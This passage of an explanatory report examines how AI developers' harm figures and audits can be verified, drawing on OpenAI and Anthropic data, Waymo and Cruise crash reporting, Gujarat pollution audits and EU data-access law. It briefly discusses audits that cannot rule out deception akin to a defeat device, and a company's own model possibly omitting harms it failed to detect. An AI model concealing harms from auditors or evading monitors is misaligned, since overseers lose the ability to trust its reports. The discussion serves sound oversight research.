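OpenAI said in October 2025 that its future measurements might not be comparable with its figures at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gave no new prevalence figures. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, their number would have grown to more than 1.35 million a week, but the share may have risen or fallen.

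Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the New York Times in October 2025 that the company had released its percentages without any from earlier months for comparison. He called on it to publish such data regularly. Regular figures would be more useful than a single estimate, even if the classifier was imperfect, because a constant error matters less for judging whether the problem is getting worse.

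The next large release, on 7 October 2026, was about teenagers. OpenAI said that teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

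An average of 15 minutes can hide a small group of very heavy users, who are the ones most likely to worry a parent. If two per cent of ten million teenagers were heavy users, that would be 200,000 people. The figure on reminders needs a comparison, since many chats would end within any given five minutes without one. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random selection of long conversations and comparing how many users stopped with and without them.

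The figures can cover only users whom OpenAI recognises as teenagers. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the company has not disclosed how well it detects teens who are logged out or gave a false age. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, so missing even a small percentage of teenagers could leave millions of them out of the statistics. Teens who lied about their age to avoid restrictions may also use the chatbot differently from those who didn't.

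Usage times are also irrelevant to the institute's dispute with OpenAI over whether parental alerts work. Better evidence would be the number of alerts sent to parents, the delay before each one, and the share of flagged conversations on linked accounts that produced no alert. These figures should be in OpenAI's records, and it could publish them without revealing what any teenager wrote.

### Anthropic's Clio

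Some developers use automatic summaries to study conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such system, which works in four steps.

1. The company's model, Claude, reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries lie close together, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
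3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a description. The system discards clusters that come from too few users.
4. Claude checks the descriptions for private details and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and it identified the right topic about 94% of the time. Anthropic later applied it to a question closer to harm. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal, a category that included coaching and advice on relationships.

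Anthropic's 2.9% and OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment can't be used to rank the companies or to conclude that Claude's users are more dependent. Anthropic counted conversations on a broad range of subjects, while OpenAI counted users who showed a warning sign.

Outsiders can test the Clio method by building their own version and running it on public chat datasets, but they can't check Anthropic's findings without the original conversations, or at least a labelled sample of them. The published results also depend on how Claude interprets its own conversations. If Claude doesn't detect that it is encouraging a delusion, it may well summarise the exchange as help with a physics theory.

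Clio's privacy protection also makes it less suitable for detecting rare harms. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million would contain about ten cases, and a rule that hides clusters with fewer than 100 users would remove them all. The summaries are useful for learning what large numbers of people do with a chatbot, but for rare harms a company needs a classifier for the specific problem, along with the error rates that OpenAI left out.

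### Less disclosure than before

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Companies scored worst on training data, computing resources and what happens after release, including effects on users. The article also quotes the co-chairs of Stanford's AI Index, who say "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report."

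The 18-point fall overstates how much any one company has changed. The 2025 edition revised the questions, adding some about usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. A new entrant with a low score pulls the average down even if every other company discloses as much as before. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a detailed but mistaken figure could still earn points. The index is better evidence that little information is available about effects on users than that developers have become much more secretive in a year.

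### X's assessment of its own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks that their services pose to society. X has published three annual reports under this rule. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of them assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform.

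Whether X broke the law depends partly on what counts as its service. A platform could argue that a chatbot is a separate product with its own rules. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which she found comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The European Commission is investigating. If platforms could choose which built-in products to leave out, their reports could omit the riskiest ones and still contain no false statements.

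The reports did cover child sexual abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls contained the risk, and rated the material's spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. She also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

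A low rating made before the image-editing feature existed may have been right at the time, but an outsider could hardly have tested it because X did not define "low" with figures. X could have stated how many such images it removed in a year, how many views they received before removal, and how many a random sample of posts suggested it had missed. Outsiders could then have compared any later rise with those figures. Vergnolle also found that the reports treated child protection mostly as checking ages and controlling minors' access to X, which does little for a child whose photo somebody else uploads.

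### Counting disengagements and crashes

Self-driving cars have the most developed compulsory reporting system of any AI product. Every crash happens at a definite time and place, and miles driven are a natural basis for calculating crash rates. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a count can be accurate and still not answer the question people use it to answer, especially which company's system is safer.

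California's older reporting rules required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their test miles and every disengagement, meaning each time the software handed control back to the human test driver or the driver took over for safety. The reports are useful for identifying the kinds of situation a company's software handles badly, and perhaps for tracking one company over time if its routes stay the same.

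California's disengagement reports are a poor way to compare companies, and the state's motor vehicle department did not intend them for that purpose. Suppose one firm has a disengagement every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and another has one every 2,000 miles in central San Francisco. The second firm may well have the better software. A firm that tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt will also report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though its tests put the public at less risk. The reports left out simulations, private roads and testing in other states, and different rules applied once a service moved from testing to deployment. The department has since adopted broader safety reporting, so the new data will not be fully comparable with the old.

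The Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, requires certain manufacturers and operators to report qualifying crashes involving either automated driving or driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. These reports help investigators notice dangerous patterns, such as repeated crashes into parked fire engines, and a single serious report may be enough to start an inquiry.

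Lin and colleagues give several reasons why the counts can't be used to rank companies. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and the order does not relate crashes to miles driven. Companies also differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. If two carmakers' systems were each involved in 100 reportable crashes, a company that receives automatic signals from its cars might report 95, while one that hears about crashes from customers and lawyers might report 30. The first would look about three times as dangerous in the public data.

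### Waymo's miles

Studies that adjust for exposure divide crashes by distance driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has published the best-known ones. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2024) covers 7.14 million miles driven with no human at the wheel. It estimates 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% below the rate of 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities.

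Those rates imply about four injury crashes where human drivers would have had 20. Four is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The human benchmark is another source of error, since people don't report all their minor crashes to the police and researchers have to adjust for the missing ones. If the adjustment made the human rate 25% too high, Waymo's rate would still be 75% lower.

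It did not cover deaths, which are too rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 deaths in 7.14 million miles. If a company has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is roughly

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

To show a death rate below one per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

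Waymo's later studies reduce the problem of small numbers. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles and reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo then published data covering 127 million miles driven by the end of September 2025, reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. In a separate study of 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers would have produced. Insurance claims are useful because injured people file them whether or not the operator counts the crash.

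Even these larger studies apply only where Waymo drives. Lin and colleagues stress that the comparison with human drivers has to match geography, type of road and operating conditions. More miles in Phoenix, for example, would show little about how the cars would handle a Minnesota winter. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so the studies support the claim that Waymo is safer than the average driver there, but not the stronger claim that it is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports, but the mileage and most of the context come from the company. Waymo also employed the lead researchers, so they had access to its data but were not independent of it.

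### What Cruise left out

A compulsory report can also omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A compulsory report that Cruise filed on the crash left out the dragging.

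Cruise's initial report to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the full recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

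This crash would have counted as one injury crash whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging, so a study of crash rates would not have revealed the omission. But the dragging mattered most for judging the software, because the software initiated that movement, whereas the first impact followed another driver's mistake. Regulators had the power to demand the video, but an independent monitor working from crash records does not.

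Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash out of the public file as confidential business information. Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes in 2025. The public could still count the crashes but had little chance of telling whether Tesla's software was at fault.

### What makes a developer figure checkable

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must hold for a measurement to support a given claim. The contract starts with the claim and works back to the evidence, because people who start with whatever data exist may overinterpret them. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave open how well it transfers from cars to other AI systems. Much of it can be turned into a short list of things for a developer to release. The last column applies the list to OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning.

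| Item | What the developer should release | OpenAI's October 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The full labelling instructions, with borderline examples and whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a user | A one-line description; the unit is clear |
| Sampling frame | Which products, countries, ages and dates it covers, what it excludes, and how many cases the company examined | Users active in "a given week"; no date or sample size |
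| Classifier error | Sensitivity and false positive rate for the same unit, with the number of cases that people labelled by hand | An explanation of the trade-off, but no rates |
| Denominator | The total number of users, conversations or miles for the same period and population | A rounded total of weekly users, announced separately |
| Changes over time | Repeated figures, with the dates of changes to the product, the definition and the classifier | A warning that later figures may not be comparable |

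Changes over time are hardest to report for a company that keeps improving its classifier. To separate real changes from changes in the classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same sample whenever it switches. If the old one flags 0.15% of a week's conversations and the new one flags 0.20% of the same conversations, the difference comes from the classifier. If the company later reports 0.22%, readers will know that only 0.02 percentage points of the rise from 0.15% could be a real increase.

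A company could provide all of these items without publishing anyone's conversations. Error rates and sample sizes are a few numbers each, and a company that has measured its classifier properly already has them. The labelling instructions are more sensitive, because they might help people evade the filters, but the company could show them to outside researchers under an agreement. Those researchers could label a random selection of flagged and unflagged conversations on the company's computers and publish only the totals.

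## What makes an independent measurement credible?

If a company chooses and pays the outside researchers who label conversations on its computers, it can stop hiring those whose results it dislikes. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the trial had to hire and pay a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

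Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said 10,000 rupees, about $200, would buy a report. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up readings.

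The researchers and the regulator ran the trial on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
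3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Re-checking a fifth of the readings is enough to make cheating risky. A team of auditors could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it invented the readings at all 15, and each plant had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, it would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every re-check.

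Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, including 73% in the narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

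About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for much of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell by nearly half.

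The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. More truthful measurement reduced pollution mainly where a penalty was likely.

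The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The changes probably depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even with re-checks. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

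Gujarat later adopted re-checks and random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015. A regulator elsewhere that copied only random assignment could not count on the same results.

### Automated monitors in China

Replacing people with machines is another way to stop false reporting. Until about 2012, local environment bureaus in China collected air quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on these readings. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network that transmits readings in real time, so that officials could no longer leave out the worst hours or enter a lower number.

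*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities just before and after China automated its air pollution monitoring. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level afterwards. The stations used the same PM10 instruments as before, and satellite readings showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Reported sulphur dioxide levels showed no clear jump either. Officials had less reason to hide sulphur dioxide because PM10 nearly always determined the index on which the government judged them.

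Automation did not end the manipulation. According to the environment ministry, officials commonly sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. Others focused on cleaning the air near the monitors. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away.

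In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself, much as in the Gujarat reform. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, show that cities then began to award other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same. By a rough calculation, this offset between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities.

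Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, raises two fair objections. The satellite data average the air over squares about 10 km wide, so if a city moved polluting work a few kilometres from a station, the station's lower reading would be accurate even though the satellite showed no change. A city might also hire the firm for convenience, since its staff are already there. But collusion does happen, and Yang describes a case in Linfen, where people blocked air inlets and sprayed sensors, cutting readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, including staff of the private operator.

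### How cheap sensors gained acceptance

Officials doubted cheap air sensors more than they doubted the people using them. A PurpleAir sensor costs about $250 and estimates the amount of fine particles in the air from how much laser light they scatter. Its raw readings are about 40% too high in most of the United States, partly because particles swell in damp air and scatter more light.

To correct this, air agencies installed sensors beside their official monitors, as EPA's *PurpleAir PM2.5 Performance Across the US* describes. Researchers at the agency then looked for a formula that would turn one set of readings into the other. They settled on

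corrected reading = 0.524 × raw reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

with particles in micrograms per cubic metre and humidity in per cent. If a sensor shows 13 and the humidity is 40%, the corrected reading is 9.1. The formula reduced the typical error from 8 micrograms to 3, at sites where the average was 9. That is still a large error on a clean day, but it matters much less in wildfire smoke, when levels can pass 100.

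The EPA and the US Forest Service added the corrected readings to their official smoke map (Evans, Larkin and colleagues, 2021, *AirNow Fire and Smoke Map*). The EPA has also published test procedures and performance targets for such sensors. Before a group starts using them, it can write a quality plan that states where the sensors will go, how often someone will check them against a reference monitor, and which readings to discard. If the group publishes the plan, critics can check whether it discarded any readings it had planned to keep.

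In extreme smoke, the sensors' readings differed from those of official monitors enough to confuse the public. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* proposes a different curve for very high levels. With that curve, most of the outdoor sensors tested met the EPA's targets. A single national formula is simpler but loses some accuracy, because dust and smoke scatter light differently. No formula can correct for a sensor placed too close to a local source of smoke, such as a barbecue.

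An AI researcher can calibrate a classifier in much the same way, by running it on conversations that clinicians have already labelled. A closer equivalent would be for a developer to let outsiders run their classifier on the same random sample of conversations as the developer's classifier. They could then publish how often the two classifiers disagreed and have people review the disagreements, without releasing the conversations. But while the air agencies had no stake in making the sensors look bad, a developer may prefer to keep the comparison private if an outsider's classifier flags more harm than its own.

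### The conflict between access and independence

The best data on harm from an AI product usually come from the company under scrutiny. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders may lack critical information, while a company's own auditors have a conflict of interest. They favour third parties, but define these as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include staff from another department of the same company, which would do little to reduce the conflict of interest.

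Lin and colleagues see the same conflict in Waymo's crash studies but do not consider such studies invalid. They want the operator to disclose its definitions, benchmarks and assumptions, and they want independent researchers to repeat the analysis where they can.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies cannot adequately assess their own safety, because commercial pressure favours launching, testing before release misses harm that builds up over months, and in-house testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will use a chatbot. The last reason applies equally to many university teams. Williams and Scurrell also cite aviation, medicines and financial accounts, where the law requires outside scrutiny. Aviation is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the US regulator delegates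 much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

Several arrangements already exist or have had a trial, and they differ in who controls the monitor's income and access.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the monitor? | Who pays? | What can the monitor examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The plant, on visits arranged in advance |
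| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The same, with surprise re-checks by someone else |
| Platform audit under EU law | The platform | The platform | Internal data and premises |
| Evaluation by invitation | The developer | Depends on the contract | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Study without the company's help | The monitor | Donors, universities or newspapers | The product and public outputs |

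The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform selects and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor cannot sell the platform other services related to the matters audited for a year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat used to limit auditors to three years, and they still reported false results. The EU audits may well turn out better, since large audit firms have a reputation to protect and the platforms must publish the reports. But Duflo and colleagues warn that in the United States, even having a few large, well-known audit firms did not keep financial reporting reliable without oversight, and nobody in the EU system routinely repeats a random fifth of the auditor's measurements.

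Evaluators whom a developer invites in have less protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Even honest evaluators may therefore leave readers with a false impression. If ten evaluators examine a product and only the six favourable reports are published, all six could be accurate, but readers would not see the other four.

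### Assurance levels and payment

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the leading AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

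Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An audit at the levels now recommended could therefore miss the AI equivalent of Volkswagen's defeat device. The levels are useful mainly because they would make auditors state this limit. Otherwise, a reader might take "independently audited" to mean that someone had checked everything.

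To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. The Chinese case suggests that disclosure alone will not be enough. Fisman and colleagues found the cities' contracts in a government database that was public at the time, and this had not prevented the deals. A rule against auditors taking other work from the companies they audit would address the problem more directly, and it should cover grants and free computing power as well as consulting.

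Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to having the company pay its auditor "should also be urgently explored". Regulators could adapt the model used in Gujarat. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into a pool, a public body would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat a random part of the work. For a chatbot, the second team could rerun a tenth of the prompts or relabel a tenth of the conversations. This would work less well with only three or four qualified auditors, because each developer would meet the same ones repeatedly and both sides would have reasons to stay on good terms. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. Their criticism of the present contracts still carries weight because these groups have direct experience of them.

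Even a well-run audit would not necessarily produce a rate of harm, because much of the proposal concerns checking companies' claims and safety practices. An auditor could confirm how OpenAI arrived at its 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, but if a company has published no figure, the auditor would need a mandate to measure the rate.

### Common objections to independent AI studies

Companies can object that researchers' prompts are unusual, which matters for estimates of prevalence but not for a finding that the product can give a harmful answer. Publishing every prompt and response lets readers judge how far-fetched the test was. Researchers can also pre-register the test by depositing a dated plan before it begins, which prevents them from trying 500 prompts and reporting only the worst 60. The plan can stay sealed until the test is over so that the company can't prepare for it. Neither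 step shows how often users ask such questions. Measuring that requires a random sample of users' prompts from the company.

Some of the best-known AI studies come from campaign groups, which may choose alarming prompts, define harm broadly or put the worst number in the headline. Their work should be checked, but developers have at least as strong an interest in the opposite result. Auditors in Gujarat misreported to please their clients, even though they weren't campaigning for anything. The best safeguard against bias is replication by people with different interests, which often requires no access to the developer's data. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, both found well over a million sexualised Grok images, so a campaign group's bias can hardly explain the result.

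The objection that nobody has validated the classifier is often correct, and outside researchers can do much to fix this themselves. They should have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the classifier's output, then publish the false positive and false negative rates. For public images or posts, researchers can do this without the company's help. For private chats, they may have only logs from people who were harmed, and a classifier that works on those logs may produce many more false positives among ordinary users. Measuring that rate requires ordinary users' conversations, which the company has.

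Companies also reply that a study tested an old version. They may be right that the result no longer holds, since Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An old result is still good evidence of what users received at the time, which matters to anyone harmed then. If the company says it has fixed the fault, researchers who saved their prompts can rerun them along with new ones of the same kind. Once the company has withdrawn the old model, however, they cannot reproduce the original result by rerunning the prompts. Outsiders also need to know which version answered them, which companies could disclose in a public log of changes without exposing any user's data.

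### The developers' case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to share everything. Chat logs are private, and details of a safety filter can help people evade it. Anyone with access to a model's weights could leak them. Outsiders can also misread what they see. In the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts, OpenAI's records could show more reliably than the testers' records whether the accounts had finished linking.

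These reasons support different restrictions. Privacy is a strong reason not to release raw chat logs, but it hardly applies to error rates and totals. Security is a strong reason to protect model weights and filter details, but researchers can count harmful conversations without either. The risk of misunderstanding is, if anything, a reason to give researchers more context. It also justifies letting the company correct factual errors before publication, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as long as the company cannot influence the conclusions.

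They also suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publishing a redacted report while the board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full one. Another suggestion is to use AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. That would protect users, but if the company's own model wrote the summaries, they might omit the same harms the model had failed to detect in the conversations.

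Outsiders could check some of a company's figures without reading users' messages. Independent monitors could supply known cases, as in the blind test of methane satellites. For example, they could use test accounts to hold 200 conversations that clearly meet the company's published definition of suicidal planning. After the company had finished its count for that week, they would identify the accounts and ask how many of the 200 conversations it had flagged. If it had flagged 160, the classifier's sensitivity on those conversations would be 80%, give or take about six percentage points. The company would have to disclose only that one number, which concerns the monitors' own accounts. However, staged conversations may be easier to detect than real ones, and the test would not measure false alarms.

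## What legal right do outsiders have to the data?

A developer can refuse a blind test of its classifier, or refuse to let outsiders label its conversations, unless a law requires it to cooperate. Pollution law often requires companies to disclose what they release. For AI, the closest equivalent is an EU rule that lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online services, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had reportedly approved no requests. Under other laws, information about AI harm goes to public authorities or to the opposing side in a lawsuit, and the public sees little of it.

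### What environmental law gives the public

American factories that discharge waste into rivers need a permit, which normally requires them to measure the discharge and file regular reports. Anyone can read these reports. The Clean Water Act lets a company keep trade secrets out of public files, but data on what it discharges cannot count as a trade secret.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law applies to facilities in certain industries that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year they must report how much of that chemical they released into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures for each facility. Many of the figures are estimates because the law does not require companies to take new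 measurements, but residents have a number to check.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty in force mainly in Europe and Central Asia, adds a right to request unpublished environmental information from public authorities. Anyone may make a request without giving a reason. The authority has a month to answer, or two if the request is large or complicated. It may refuse in order to protect commercial secrets, but this exception does not cover information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. A person whose request fails can appeal to a court or another independent body.

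The right applies to public authorities, and England's privatised water companies argued that they were not. In 2015 a tribunal ruled that they were, because the law gives them powers that ordinary companies lack. The ruling allowed the researchers who looked for past sewage spills to demand a water company's flow readings. AI companies have no such powers, so the convention would not cover their chat logs even if the logs counted as environmental information.

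### Requests for internal data under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request the data to study "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, human rights, public health, minors and mental well-being (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

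National authorities known as Digital Services Coordinators decide who qualifies. Many of the decisions fall to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. When the EU's list had 25 services, Ireland was responsible for 15 of them, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the requested data for the requested period. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or what the company does about them, and the researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge. Most newspapers, residents' groups and private individuals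 therefore cannot apply. Non-profit organisations can apply if research is their main purpose, and applicants do not have to be based in the EU.

A request goes through several stages, which the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* sets out from the Irish side.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the researcher's own country or directly to the one where the service has its EU base. The researcher's own coordinator can give only a preliminary opinion.
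2. The coordinator where the service is based makes the decision, for which the implementing rules allow 80 working days.
3. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
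5. The two sides may go to mediation, and the company can also challenge the request in court.
6. The researcher signs an access agreement and receives the data. The coordinator can end the access later if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

A company therefore can't refuse data because a study might embarrass it. But the exception for trade secrets gives it more room to refuse than a polluter has. A developer could argue that its safety classifier's error rates are a trade secret, while a factory can't claim that about its discharge. A coordinator would then have to decide whether publishing the error rates would help a competitor.

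Requests for personal data have to comply with EU privacy law, so researchers usually have to write a formal assessment of the risks to the people whose data they want. The coordinator can also require them to work in a secure computing environment from which they can't copy the raw data. These strict safeguards address much of the privacy objection to sharing chat logs, but they also make applying more work.

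Applicants have to specify data they have never seen. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that researchers lack inside knowledge of what the platforms collect. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, considers the catalogues still superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Users of the Toxics Release Inventory have an easier task because the government lists the chemicals in advance.

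Article 40 does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made, anonymised sets of numbers. That reading could exclude internal documents and the text of conversations. However, the implementing rules list data on content moderation systems and test results for new features among their examples. A request for a classifier's error rates therefore looks reasonable, although no court has ruled on one.

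### Publicly accessible data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company and need no coordinator's approval. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and collect only what they need to study systemic risks. They do not have to belong to a research organisation, so campaign groups can use this route.

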